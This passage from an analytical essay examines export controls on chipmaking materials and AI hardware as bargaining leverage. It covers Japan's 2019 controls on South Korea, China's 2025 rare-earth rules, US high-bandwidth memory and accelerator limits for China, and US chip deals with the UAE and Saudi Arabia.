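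Waiting for licences probably caused much of the initial fall, and South Korean firms' switch to other suppliers explains why the trade did not recover. Kim points out that Japan never banned a shipment and attributes the fall to switching, but that can't explain all of it. Japanese finance ministry figures in The Japan Times (2019) show that the volume fell by 83.7% between June and July, and few chipmakers could have qualified a replacement in a month. CISTEC reports that the first licences for hydrogen fluoride gas took about 50 to 90 days. Japan did not approve any exports of the liquid form until November, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

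Photoresist imports nearly doubled in July because chipmakers were stockpiling. In Kim's model, the contrast with hydrogen fluoride comes from how much of each material Japan supplied at the start. Buyers stockpile when they have almost no other source and switch suppliers when they have alternatives.

The totals are a poor guide to trade in the photoresist that Japan restricted, because this was mainly the type used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity. The best clue is South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium. Makioka and Zhang estimate that their value rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, as it would if buyers had moved to the expensive EUV type. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth from a Belgian company part-owned by the Japanese firm JSR, which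 got around the Japanese licensing system but left Samsung dependent on a Japanese company.

**Fluorinated polyimide.** Makioka and Zhang found no clear effect, but again the restricted product was a tiny part of the customs category. South Korea's initial dependence on Japan is also uncertain. Japan's share of South Korean imports was 94% according to industry data in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*, 45% according to Kim, and 21% according to Makioka and Zhang. The two academic papers used different customs codes, both much broader than the restricted product.

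### How Samsung and SK hynix coped

Samsung and SK hynix had been preparing since late 2018, according to ETNews. When the controls began, they sent purchasing teams around the world, and Samsung's Lee Jae-yong went to Japan. Both companies also asked a South Korean supplier for more hydrogen fluoride, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Samsung steps up efforts to keep supplying microchip market* (2019). The South Korean producer Soulbrain finished a plant for high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride in early 2020. SK Materials, then part of the same business group as SK hynix, began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas in mid-2020.

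In October 2019, South Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production. The chipmakers were lucky with the timing, because demand for memory was weak in the second half of 2019. They would probably have lost far more sales if the same interruption had come during the shortage of 2026.

The switch away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride lasted, with Japan's share of South Korean imports falling from 32.2% in 2019 to 7.7% in 2022, according to South Korean trade association figures in Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Japan's share fell less for photoresist, from 88.3% to 77.4%, and for polyimide, from 42.9% to 33.3%. The economist Jeong In-gyo said South Korean firms had been paying 110 or 120 won to replace materials that would have cost 100 won from Japan.

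Some Japanese suppliers lost business as well. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a leading producer of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, fell 88% in the third quarter of 2019. Japan as a whole lost less, because its exporters found other customers. In the 2023 version of their paper, Makioka and Zhang estimated that the controls raised Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States by 94.6%.

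Goodman, Kim and VerWey predicted in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (2019) that South Korean chipmakers would eventually buy much less from Japan throughout the supply chain. That came true for hydrogen fluoride but not for the most advanced materials. Three Japanese firms hold 97% of the market for EUV photoresist, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025). HBM has added new dependencies. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) reports that SK hynix gets underfill, a material essential for stacking the chips, almost exclusively from the Japanese company Namics. If South Korea tried to use HBM as a chokepoint, Japan would still have a chokepoint further up the supply chain.

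### What Japan obtained

Japan restored bulk licences for the three chemicals in March 2023, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. In *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), METI also credited South Korea with improving its export controls. Those improvements were a gain for Japan if its stated reason for the controls was the real one, but the withdrawal of the complaint was not a gain, because South Korea had filed it in response to the controls.

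Japan also got much of what it wanted on forced labour. On 6 March 2023, South Korea announced a plan for a South Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, to pay the plaintiffs. METI announced new talks on export controls the same day. Its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, called the two issues "completely unrelated" (*Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023)) and said South Korea's decision to suspend its WTO case had made the talks possible.

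The timing suggests that the two governments were settling both disputes together, but it is much weaker evidence that the controls forced South Korea to give way. The controls lasted 44 months, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023). By the time they ended, South Korea had a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan, and its chipmakers had largely replaced the material that the controls had hit hardest. The settlement therefore looks more like a deal both governments wanted than a concession South Korea made under threat.

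### China's rare-earth rules of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Chipmakers depend on them partly because chipmaking equipment contains rare-earth magnets and lasers. China mined 61% and refined 91% of the world's supply of the major rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

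In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. On 9 October, it announced controls on five more, along with processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. Foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to export covered products made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. The United States had long used a similar method to control chips made abroad.

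The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 61 contained special provisions for advanced chips and AI. Officials were to review applications case by case if the buyer wanted the materials for any of these purposes:

- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the equipment and materials used to produce such chips
- researching AI with potential military uses

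The logic limit easily covers the processors in leading accelerators. The memory limit covers flash storage but not HBM, whose stacks have far fewer layers. The rules could still have affected HBM makers through their equipment suppliers.

Unlike a ban, case-by-case review would have let Chinese officials approve one chipmaker and delay another. Officials would also have learned from the applications who was building what, much as in the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe. The provision on military AI came closest to addressing deployment, but it concerned the intended use of the rare earths and did not require any developer to change who could use a model or with which safeguards.

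### The truce with the United States

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On 7 November, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026 (Chen and Woo, 2025). The rule on foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect.

In return, the United States agreed to suspend a new rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms, according to FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025). It also extended a pause on some tariffs and dropped a 100% tariff threatened for November (Fortune, 2025). Trump had threatened that tariff in response to the rare-earth controls, so dropping it left China no better off than before the controls. The suspension of the subsidiary rule is better evidence of leverage, because the United States had issued that rule before China acted. But the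 two governments were bargaining over many issues at once, so the rare-earth controls may not have been the only reason for the suspension.

On 9 November 2026, China extended its one-year suspension of new rare earth controls by two months while it negotiated a longer-lasting deal with the United States (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It later did the same for its suspension of a separate ban on selling certain chip metals to the United States (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

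| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 rules, including those on foreign-made goods, advanced chips and military AI | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, introduced in April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

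China therefore kept a working licensing system throughout the truce. The seven metals still under licence include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets. The short extension leaves buyers unsure what rules will apply after January, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the Chinese government.

### Speed, substitution and concessions

China reached a deal three weeks after announcing its rules, before the most far-reaching one had taken effect. Japan's controls cut hydrogen fluoride shipments in their first month, but the dispute lasted almost four years. The immediate damage to trade therefore predicted the political result poorly, and the losses the target expected later probably mattered more.

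South Korea could expect its losses from Japan's controls on hydrogen fluoride to shrink. It already bought the chemical from China and Taiwan, and local producers expanded within about a year. Rare earth buyers face a much longer wait for alternative supplies. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Global Rift, projects that output of the two main magnet metals outside China will grow about 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030 and still leave a 36% shortfall. China's threat to restrict exports could remain useful for years, although each use strengthens the case for funding new mines and refineries elsewhere.

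The two targets also differed in how easily they could give the other side what it wanted. The US administration could suspend its own rule with a single decision. South Korea's government could not simply cancel a Supreme Court judgment, and the chipmakers harmed by Japan's controls had no say over that judgment. An AI developer is closer to the US position because it can usually change its own release policy quickly. If its home state forbids the change, though, it is as powerless to comply as Samsung and SK hynix were.

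## US limits on memory and chips for Chinese AI developers

Japan and China restricted materials several steps removed from any AI model, whereas in December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of AI chips. It said the aim was to slow China's production of those chips. The restriction also covers HBM made in South Korea. It has stayed in place while US policy on finished AI chips has changed direction several times.

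### The December 2024 rule

The rule appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, identifies HBM by its "memory bandwidth density":

density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

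Memory stacks are controlled if their bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack covering 100 square millimetres would reach that threshold at 200 gigabytes per second, and an HBM4 stack has about ten times that bandwidth. According to the bureau, every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold. A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easier to get around, because a chip designer could have used more, smaller stacks, each below the limit.

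Exporters need a licence to send controlled HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The bureau presumes it will refuse a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places, but presumes it will grant one if a company headquartered elsewhere wants the memory for its own operations there. Exporters also need a licence to send the memory to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

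One exception lets US and allied companies send slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China. If the plant has Chinese owners, the exporter must get the finished chips back and count the HBM stacks inside them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more.

Because the presumption of refusal depends on where a company is headquartered, a Chinese developer can't escape it by adding safeguards to a model, keeping the weights private or turning away certain customers. The United States is denying supply without setting conditions for restoring it. The bureau cited dangerous uses of AI, including weapons development, hacking and mass surveillance, but it tried to prevent them by limiting China's computing power. Any effect on how Chinese developers release their models comes from the resulting shortage.

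### Why Samsung and SK hynix have to comply

The bureau applies its controls to the South Korean memory makers through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. The law firm Covington (2024) explains that adding HBM to the control list brought foreign-made stacks under the version of this rule that already applied to advanced computing chips. Memory makers can hardly avoid US tools, since the bureau presumes elsewhere in the same document that making any integrated circuit involves at least one.

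South Korea's government therefore could not veto the rule. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the chokepoint is the US equipment that memory factories depend on, and the United States already had a licensing agency to control it. A memory maker that defied the rule would risk losing access to that equipment and to customers such as Nvidia, which are almost certainly worth more to it than HBM sales to China.

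The rule also avoids the tracing problem that South Korea would face if it tried to cut off a single developer. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers need HBM as a separate part, so a memory maker can usually tell that an order is for a Chinese company. The US government doesn't have to know which developer will use the accelerator. But the resulting shortage affects every Chinese developer that relies on domestic chips, whatever its models do.

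The bureau also restricted some tools for making HBM. These include machines that can etch through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with little variation across the wafer. Patel and colleagues had identified the tools for making these vias as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory lines to HBM, so the limits make it harder for a Chinese manufacturer to replace the missing imports.

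### Reversals on the H20 and H200

HBM inside a finished accelerator falls under the limits for accelerators instead of the memory rule. Chinese developers could therefore get HBM by buying Nvidia chips that the United States allowed. In early 2025, the main one was the H20, which Nvidia had designed with reduced computing power to stay within US limits. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales. In July, it said it would grant the licences, and in August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

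Something similar happened with Nvidia's much more powerful H200. After meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, Donald Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, subject to security conditions. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff. This was closer to a bargain than the memory rule was, but the reported terms were the tariff and security conditions on the chips, and none concerned how buyers released their models.

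The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology. By November 2026, several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

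The H200 chips stored in Hong Kong show how much of the Chinese shortage Beijing itself has caused. Huawei reportedly aims to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950 accelerators in 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. The stored H200s equal four-fifths of that number, and each one outperforms the Ascend 950PR.

Chinese developers can also rent accelerators abroad, but the United States has begun to restrict this too. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An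 H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them, in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The new control excludes separate HBM stacks, which remain under the 2024 rule.

### Huawei's accelerators and CXMT's memory

Chinese developers that can't buy or rent foreign accelerators have to turn to Huawei and smaller domestic designers. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders in April 2026. Huawei could not simply increase production to meet this demand, because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that reportedly makes its Ascend processors, has limited capacity on its most advanced production lines.

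Chinese AI chipmakers have also struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise output, according to people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). They increasingly look for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%, partly because memory prices have risen worldwide. The extra cost of unofficial HBM is better evidence than these increases that the US rule is working as intended, because buyers elsewhere don't pay it.

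It is hard to tell how many more accelerators Huawei could have made with unlimited HBM, since SMIC's capacity would still have limited its production. Stockpiles also delayed the effect of the rule. The bureau announced it on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls, so Chinese buyers had four weeks to add to their stocks. By the autumn of 2026, those stocks were clearly no longer enough for the chipmakers' plans.

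CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to fill the gap with HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. It had begun making small quantities by August 2026, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. By late October, it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. CXMT would therefore have to start making 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK hynix to get the same amount of working memory.

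Even the CXMT HBM3E that worked performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than comparable foreign products. But CXMT has a large business to build on, with 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could begin in 2027. Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 and sending customers samples of HBM4's successor in July 2026, so CXMT would still be at least a generation behind.

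### How Chinese developers have rationed their models

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said publicly that it lacked the hardware to serve it properly. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the company expected limited throughput (the amount of text it could process) until Huawei's new Ascend systems "ship at scale" in the second half of the year. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, the limit applied to V4-Pro, the larger version. TrendForce expected V4-Pro's price to fall as the new systems arrived, which suggests that a shortage of computing power was keeping the price high.

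DeepSeek also offered V4-Flash, a smaller model meant to serve many users cheaply, which uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time. A shortage of HBM could explain both V4-Flash and V4's memory-saving design, but so could a desire to lower costs, and developers with far more hardware also sell small models.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, ran out of capacity almost immediately after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026. Demand over 48 hours far exceeded its projections, so it suspended new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computing power for existing subscribers (TechNode, 2026). "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote on X (quoted in The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs*). It planned to reopen subscriptions in batches.

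DeepSeek's statement is better evidence than Moonshot's case that US policy had an effect. DeepSeek was waiting for specific Huawei hardware, and US controls had restricted both the foreign alternatives and Huawei's own production. But "high-end hardware" could mean too few processors as easily as too little HBM. Moonshot's problem began with a bad forecast, which could happen to any developer. The controls probably made the problem harder to fix, because Moonshot faced legal limits on seeking extra capacity that a US company would not have faced.

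Rationing also began before the HBM rule. Fortune (2024) reported in June 2024 that Chinese technology companies were limiting their AI services because they lacked chips. Kuaishou, for example, had capped the number of people who could test its video model, Kling. The earlier US controls on accelerators and the rapid growth in demand must therefore explain part of what happened later.

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, but still planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own hardware. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as a way to turn other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. The shortage makes open release more attractive, but it can't be the original reason, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing weights well before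 December 2024. Open models also attract customers who would not send their data to a Chinese service.

If the shortage encourages open release, it may worsen the safety problems the bureau cited in its justification. A developer can block a user or add a safeguard on a service it runs, but it has little control over copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

**Prices.** Chinese models are consistently cheaper than American ones, even though scarcity normally raises prices. In one week of July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese (Fortune, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributes the low prices partly to lower electricity costs. Efficiency also helps. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company had lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so focused on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). The shortage may therefore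 have indirectly helped lower prices, while limiting how much the developers could sell at those prices.

The shortage has not stopped Chinese developers from building strong models. In July 2026, Fortune placed Kimi K3 at roughly the level of Claude Fable, a leading model from Anthropic. The shortage has a clearer effect on how many people a developer can serve than on how good the best Chinese model is.

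### Slower progress or faster substitution

According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), supporters of the controls want to deny Chinese developers computing power and preserve the US lead. CXMT's low yields, the unofficial market for HBM and DeepSeek's serving limits all suggest that denying them computing power has had some effect. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Fortune (2026) likewise suggests that the controls led Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently and China to speed up its plans for domestic chips.

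DeepSeek's work with Huawei is the most prominent example of substitution. The evidence doesn't show that it ended the Chinese AI industry's reliance on foreign chips, although EqualOcean cites analysts who think it did. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that pre-training, the first of several training stages, is the most expensive. Huawei did not say which stage had used its chips. Running a finished model on Ascend hardware is useful to DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have trained V4 without foreign accelerators.

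Efficiency gains are also a weaker objection to the controls than they first appear, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods and US developers can apply them to a much larger supply of chips. These gains alone would make the controls backfire only if Chinese developers kept them to themselves or used them much better than US developers did.

The US rule has probably brought forward China's own HBM industry. CXMT decided to start production with most of its output unusable, which would make little commercial sense if Chinese chip designers could freely buy better and cheaper memory from South Korea. But continued sales might not have kept China dependent. The bureau noted in 2024 that Chinese leaders had wanted a self-reliant chip industry for decades, and Beijing restricted the H200 even after Washington had agreed to allow its sale.

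Two years after the rule, CXMT had still not reached mass production of HBM3E, and Chinese developers were short of computing power during a period of very rapid progress in AI. If those years were decisive, the delay may justify the loss of leverage. That loss would become clearer if CXMT solved its yield problems, because Chinese developers would then have much less reason to accept conditions on their models in exchange for foreign memory.

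## Chips for the Gulf in exchange for security conditions

The United States has bargained with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia over chip exports, whereas by default it refuses memory to Chinese companies whatever they promise. Both Gulf countries want to host large AI data centres and have needed US licences to import the accelerators. In return for licences, their governments and companies have accepted conditions on where the chips go, who uses them and, in at least one case, how the operator controls the models. The US government has published few of these conditions, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it obtained.

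### Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

The first of these deals was between two companies. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Microsoft, 2024). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, so an agreement with the company is close to an agreement with the state.

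G42 had already made a large concession. In late 2023, it said it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its Chinese investments and switching to non-Chinese technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. US officials had worried that China could get advanced US technology through the company. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that the White House favoured Microsoft's investment because it got Huawei out of G42. The order of events suggests that G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers to qualify for American ones.

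Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The two companies are the only parties, but they drafted it in close consultation with both governments. In November 2025, Microsoft said the agreement bound both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. It also covers "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies who a customer is before serving it. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on auditing standards, but it does not name an outside auditor or a penalty for a breach in either of its public accounts.

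G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This move may do as much as the written assurances to keep G42 in the deal, because leaving Azure would be slow and expensive.

### Chips approved and delivered

During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a much larger partnership. It reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The licences took months. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first large approval included no chips for G42, and that American companies would run the chips in their own data centres.

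| Date of approval | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and listed US companies | No licence needed, no stated limit |

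The Microsoft and G42 figures use different units. The 60,400 in Microsoft's second approval is a count of A100 equivalents. Because the A100 dates from 2020, the approval covered far fewer physical chips, all of them newer GB300s. G42's 35,000 was about a third of the 100,000 a year it would have received under the reported quota.

The first chips under the 2025 partnership arrived in the UAE in May 2026, a year after the announcement. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, disclosed the delivery. Startup Scene's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) reports that more were due in the following months. There seems to be no public count of deliveries since then to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said in September that its plan for more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity was on schedule,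 according to the Arabic-language newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security let approved organisations in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the approved US companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI. Other organisations in the UAE still need a licence. The Saudi company Humain also needs one, because the rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia.

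### OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi

The largest project that depends on these chips is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI as the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes plans to spread the later phases across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences.

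By early December 2026, builders had finished two buildings in the first phase of Stargate UAE, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings are meant to hold 200 megawatts of computing, a fifth of the project. The facility was only entering commissioning, when engineers test its systems before regular use.

### Conditions on the chips, their users and the models

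When the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the bureau would monitor them. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives no further detail. Soliman (2026), in the Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the department to publish the requirements. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies and their advisers.

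Disclosures have covered the hardware in the most detail. G42 keeps its US chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", developed with the US and UAE governments, that restricts physical and remote access, screens staff, keeps logs and separates the regulated machines from others. G42 has also announced a system that it intends to use to verify the chips' location and track their use cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

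Conditions on users are less clear. Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes customer checks, and the July 2026 rule waives the licence only if the buyer and every "end user" are on the approved list. The UAE government's approval doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors. But the explanatory text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets no separate test for customers that rent computing time on an approved company's chips, which is how most people would use them.

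The best public evidence of conditions on models comes from a Saudi university, KAUST. Its export licence for a supercomputer required controls on AI models, screening of what researchers use the machine for, and rules for handling data, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026). KAUST gave this work to a committee that had reviewed research computing proposals since 2009. The paper doesn't specify what the model controls forbid, but elsewhere it recommends controlling the export of trained weights.

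Besides the tariff and chip-security conditions that made the news, the published US terms for H200 sales to China include a promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Read literally, this could stop a developer from publishing its weights, which is a deployment decision. The public terms for G42 and Humain contain nothing comparable, and they do not specify which safeguards OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models Microsoft offers from its UAE data centres, must use.

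Some of the conditions were unrelated to how anyone runs AI. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

### Who checks, and what a breach would cost

The bureau has an export control officer in the UAE and relies partly on Emirati authorities to watch for smuggling. For KAUST, the Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as an outside security consultant. The firm discloses that its staff helped design G42's controls while working for a previous employer. In its paper, the firm recommends making such consultants a regular part of large AI exports, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the system as a success. The firm acknowledges that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, including backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

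None of the public documents sets a penalty specific to the Gulf deals, but the ordinary penalties of US export law apply, including fines and criminal charges. In February 2026, the bureau fined the toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million for illegal exports, the second-largest civil penalty it has imposed. A fine of that size would be small beside a $30 billion data centre, and losing access to the next generation of chips would hurt G42 far more.

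### Future deliveries as a way to enforce a promise

Supporters of the deals rely on that fear. A buyer that wants more chips has a reason to behave well with the ones it has, and Alvarez & Marsal describe compliance as something operators must keep demonstrating to renew their access. Breaking a promise pays only if

gain from the breach > chance of detection × value of future deliveries

Suppose a data centre operator could make $1 billion by secretly serving a banned customer, but would lose future chip deliveries worth $4 billion to it if caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $2 billion, so the operator does better by keeping its promise. With a 20% chance, the expected loss falls to $0.8 billion and cheating is profitable. Once the remaining deliveries are worth only $1 billion, the operator would be no worse off cheating even if it were certain to be caught. Staged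 delivery therefore deters cheating best early on, and it cannot make up for weak inspection. New generations of chips help because a buyer that keeps wanting them always has future deliveries to lose.

Meeting the security conditions is also fairly cheap. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a full system of controls takes 12 to 36 months to set up and adds a single-digit percentage to a project's total cost. The low cost makes the arrangement look more like a trade than coercion, although part of what Washington offered was relief from its own licensing rules.

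The shortage makes the threat to stop deliveries commercially credible, but carrying it out would be politically harder. The UAE supported the United States in the war with Iran, Microsoft plans to have spent $15.2 billion there by the end of 2029, and OpenAI is waiting for its data centre. A US government might well overlook a minor breach. The United States could set the terms because it licenses exports of the finished accelerator. South Korea had no visible part in setting them, despite its strong position in memory chips.

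Under the July 2026 rule, G42 no longer needs permission for each purchase, so the bureau has lost a regular opportunity to refuse. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. If they reapply, the bureau will consider their compliance record, so they have a strong reason to avoid a scandal before then. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, face no such deadline.

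Chips already in the country are harder to take back. Alvarez & Marsal present this as an advantage for Gulf operators, because a government can order a cloud provider to cut off a foreign customer but can't switch off machines that the customer controls. This also limits what the United States can do after a breach. Some proposals would address this by building location checks or expiring licences into the chips.

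### Weak verification, diversion and capacity abroad

Critics doubt that anyone would detect a breach. Alvarez & Marsal admit that checking how customers use a data centre is "only partially solved". An inspector could read customers' inputs and outputs, but that would conflict with confidentiality and data-protection laws. Measuring the chips' activity would expose less customer information, but it would also show less about what customers are doing. An approved customer may also sell a service to users unknown to the data centre's operator. If the chance of detection is as low as these problems suggest, the threat to stop future deliveries is a much weaker deterrent.

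Smuggling elsewhere gives critics another reason to worry. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that a group had sent billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China through Southeast Asia. Neither shows that G42 or Humain diverted chips. Removing thousands of chips from a well-known data centre would also be harder than diverting them through a reseller. The more likely risk in the Gulf is that a Chinese user gains remote access to the chips.

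The UAE's promise on China also has limits. In April 2026, 11 months after the US partnership, Huawei's cloud business began offering its AI model service in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. G42 may have kept its own promise to drop Huawei, but the country still has a Chinese alternative. Andrew Feldman, who runs the US chipmaker Cerebras, argues that this is a reason to sell to allies, so that they stay "within our technology ecosystem" (The Edge Singapore). Cerebras has built AI models with G42, so Feldman has a business interest in the trade.

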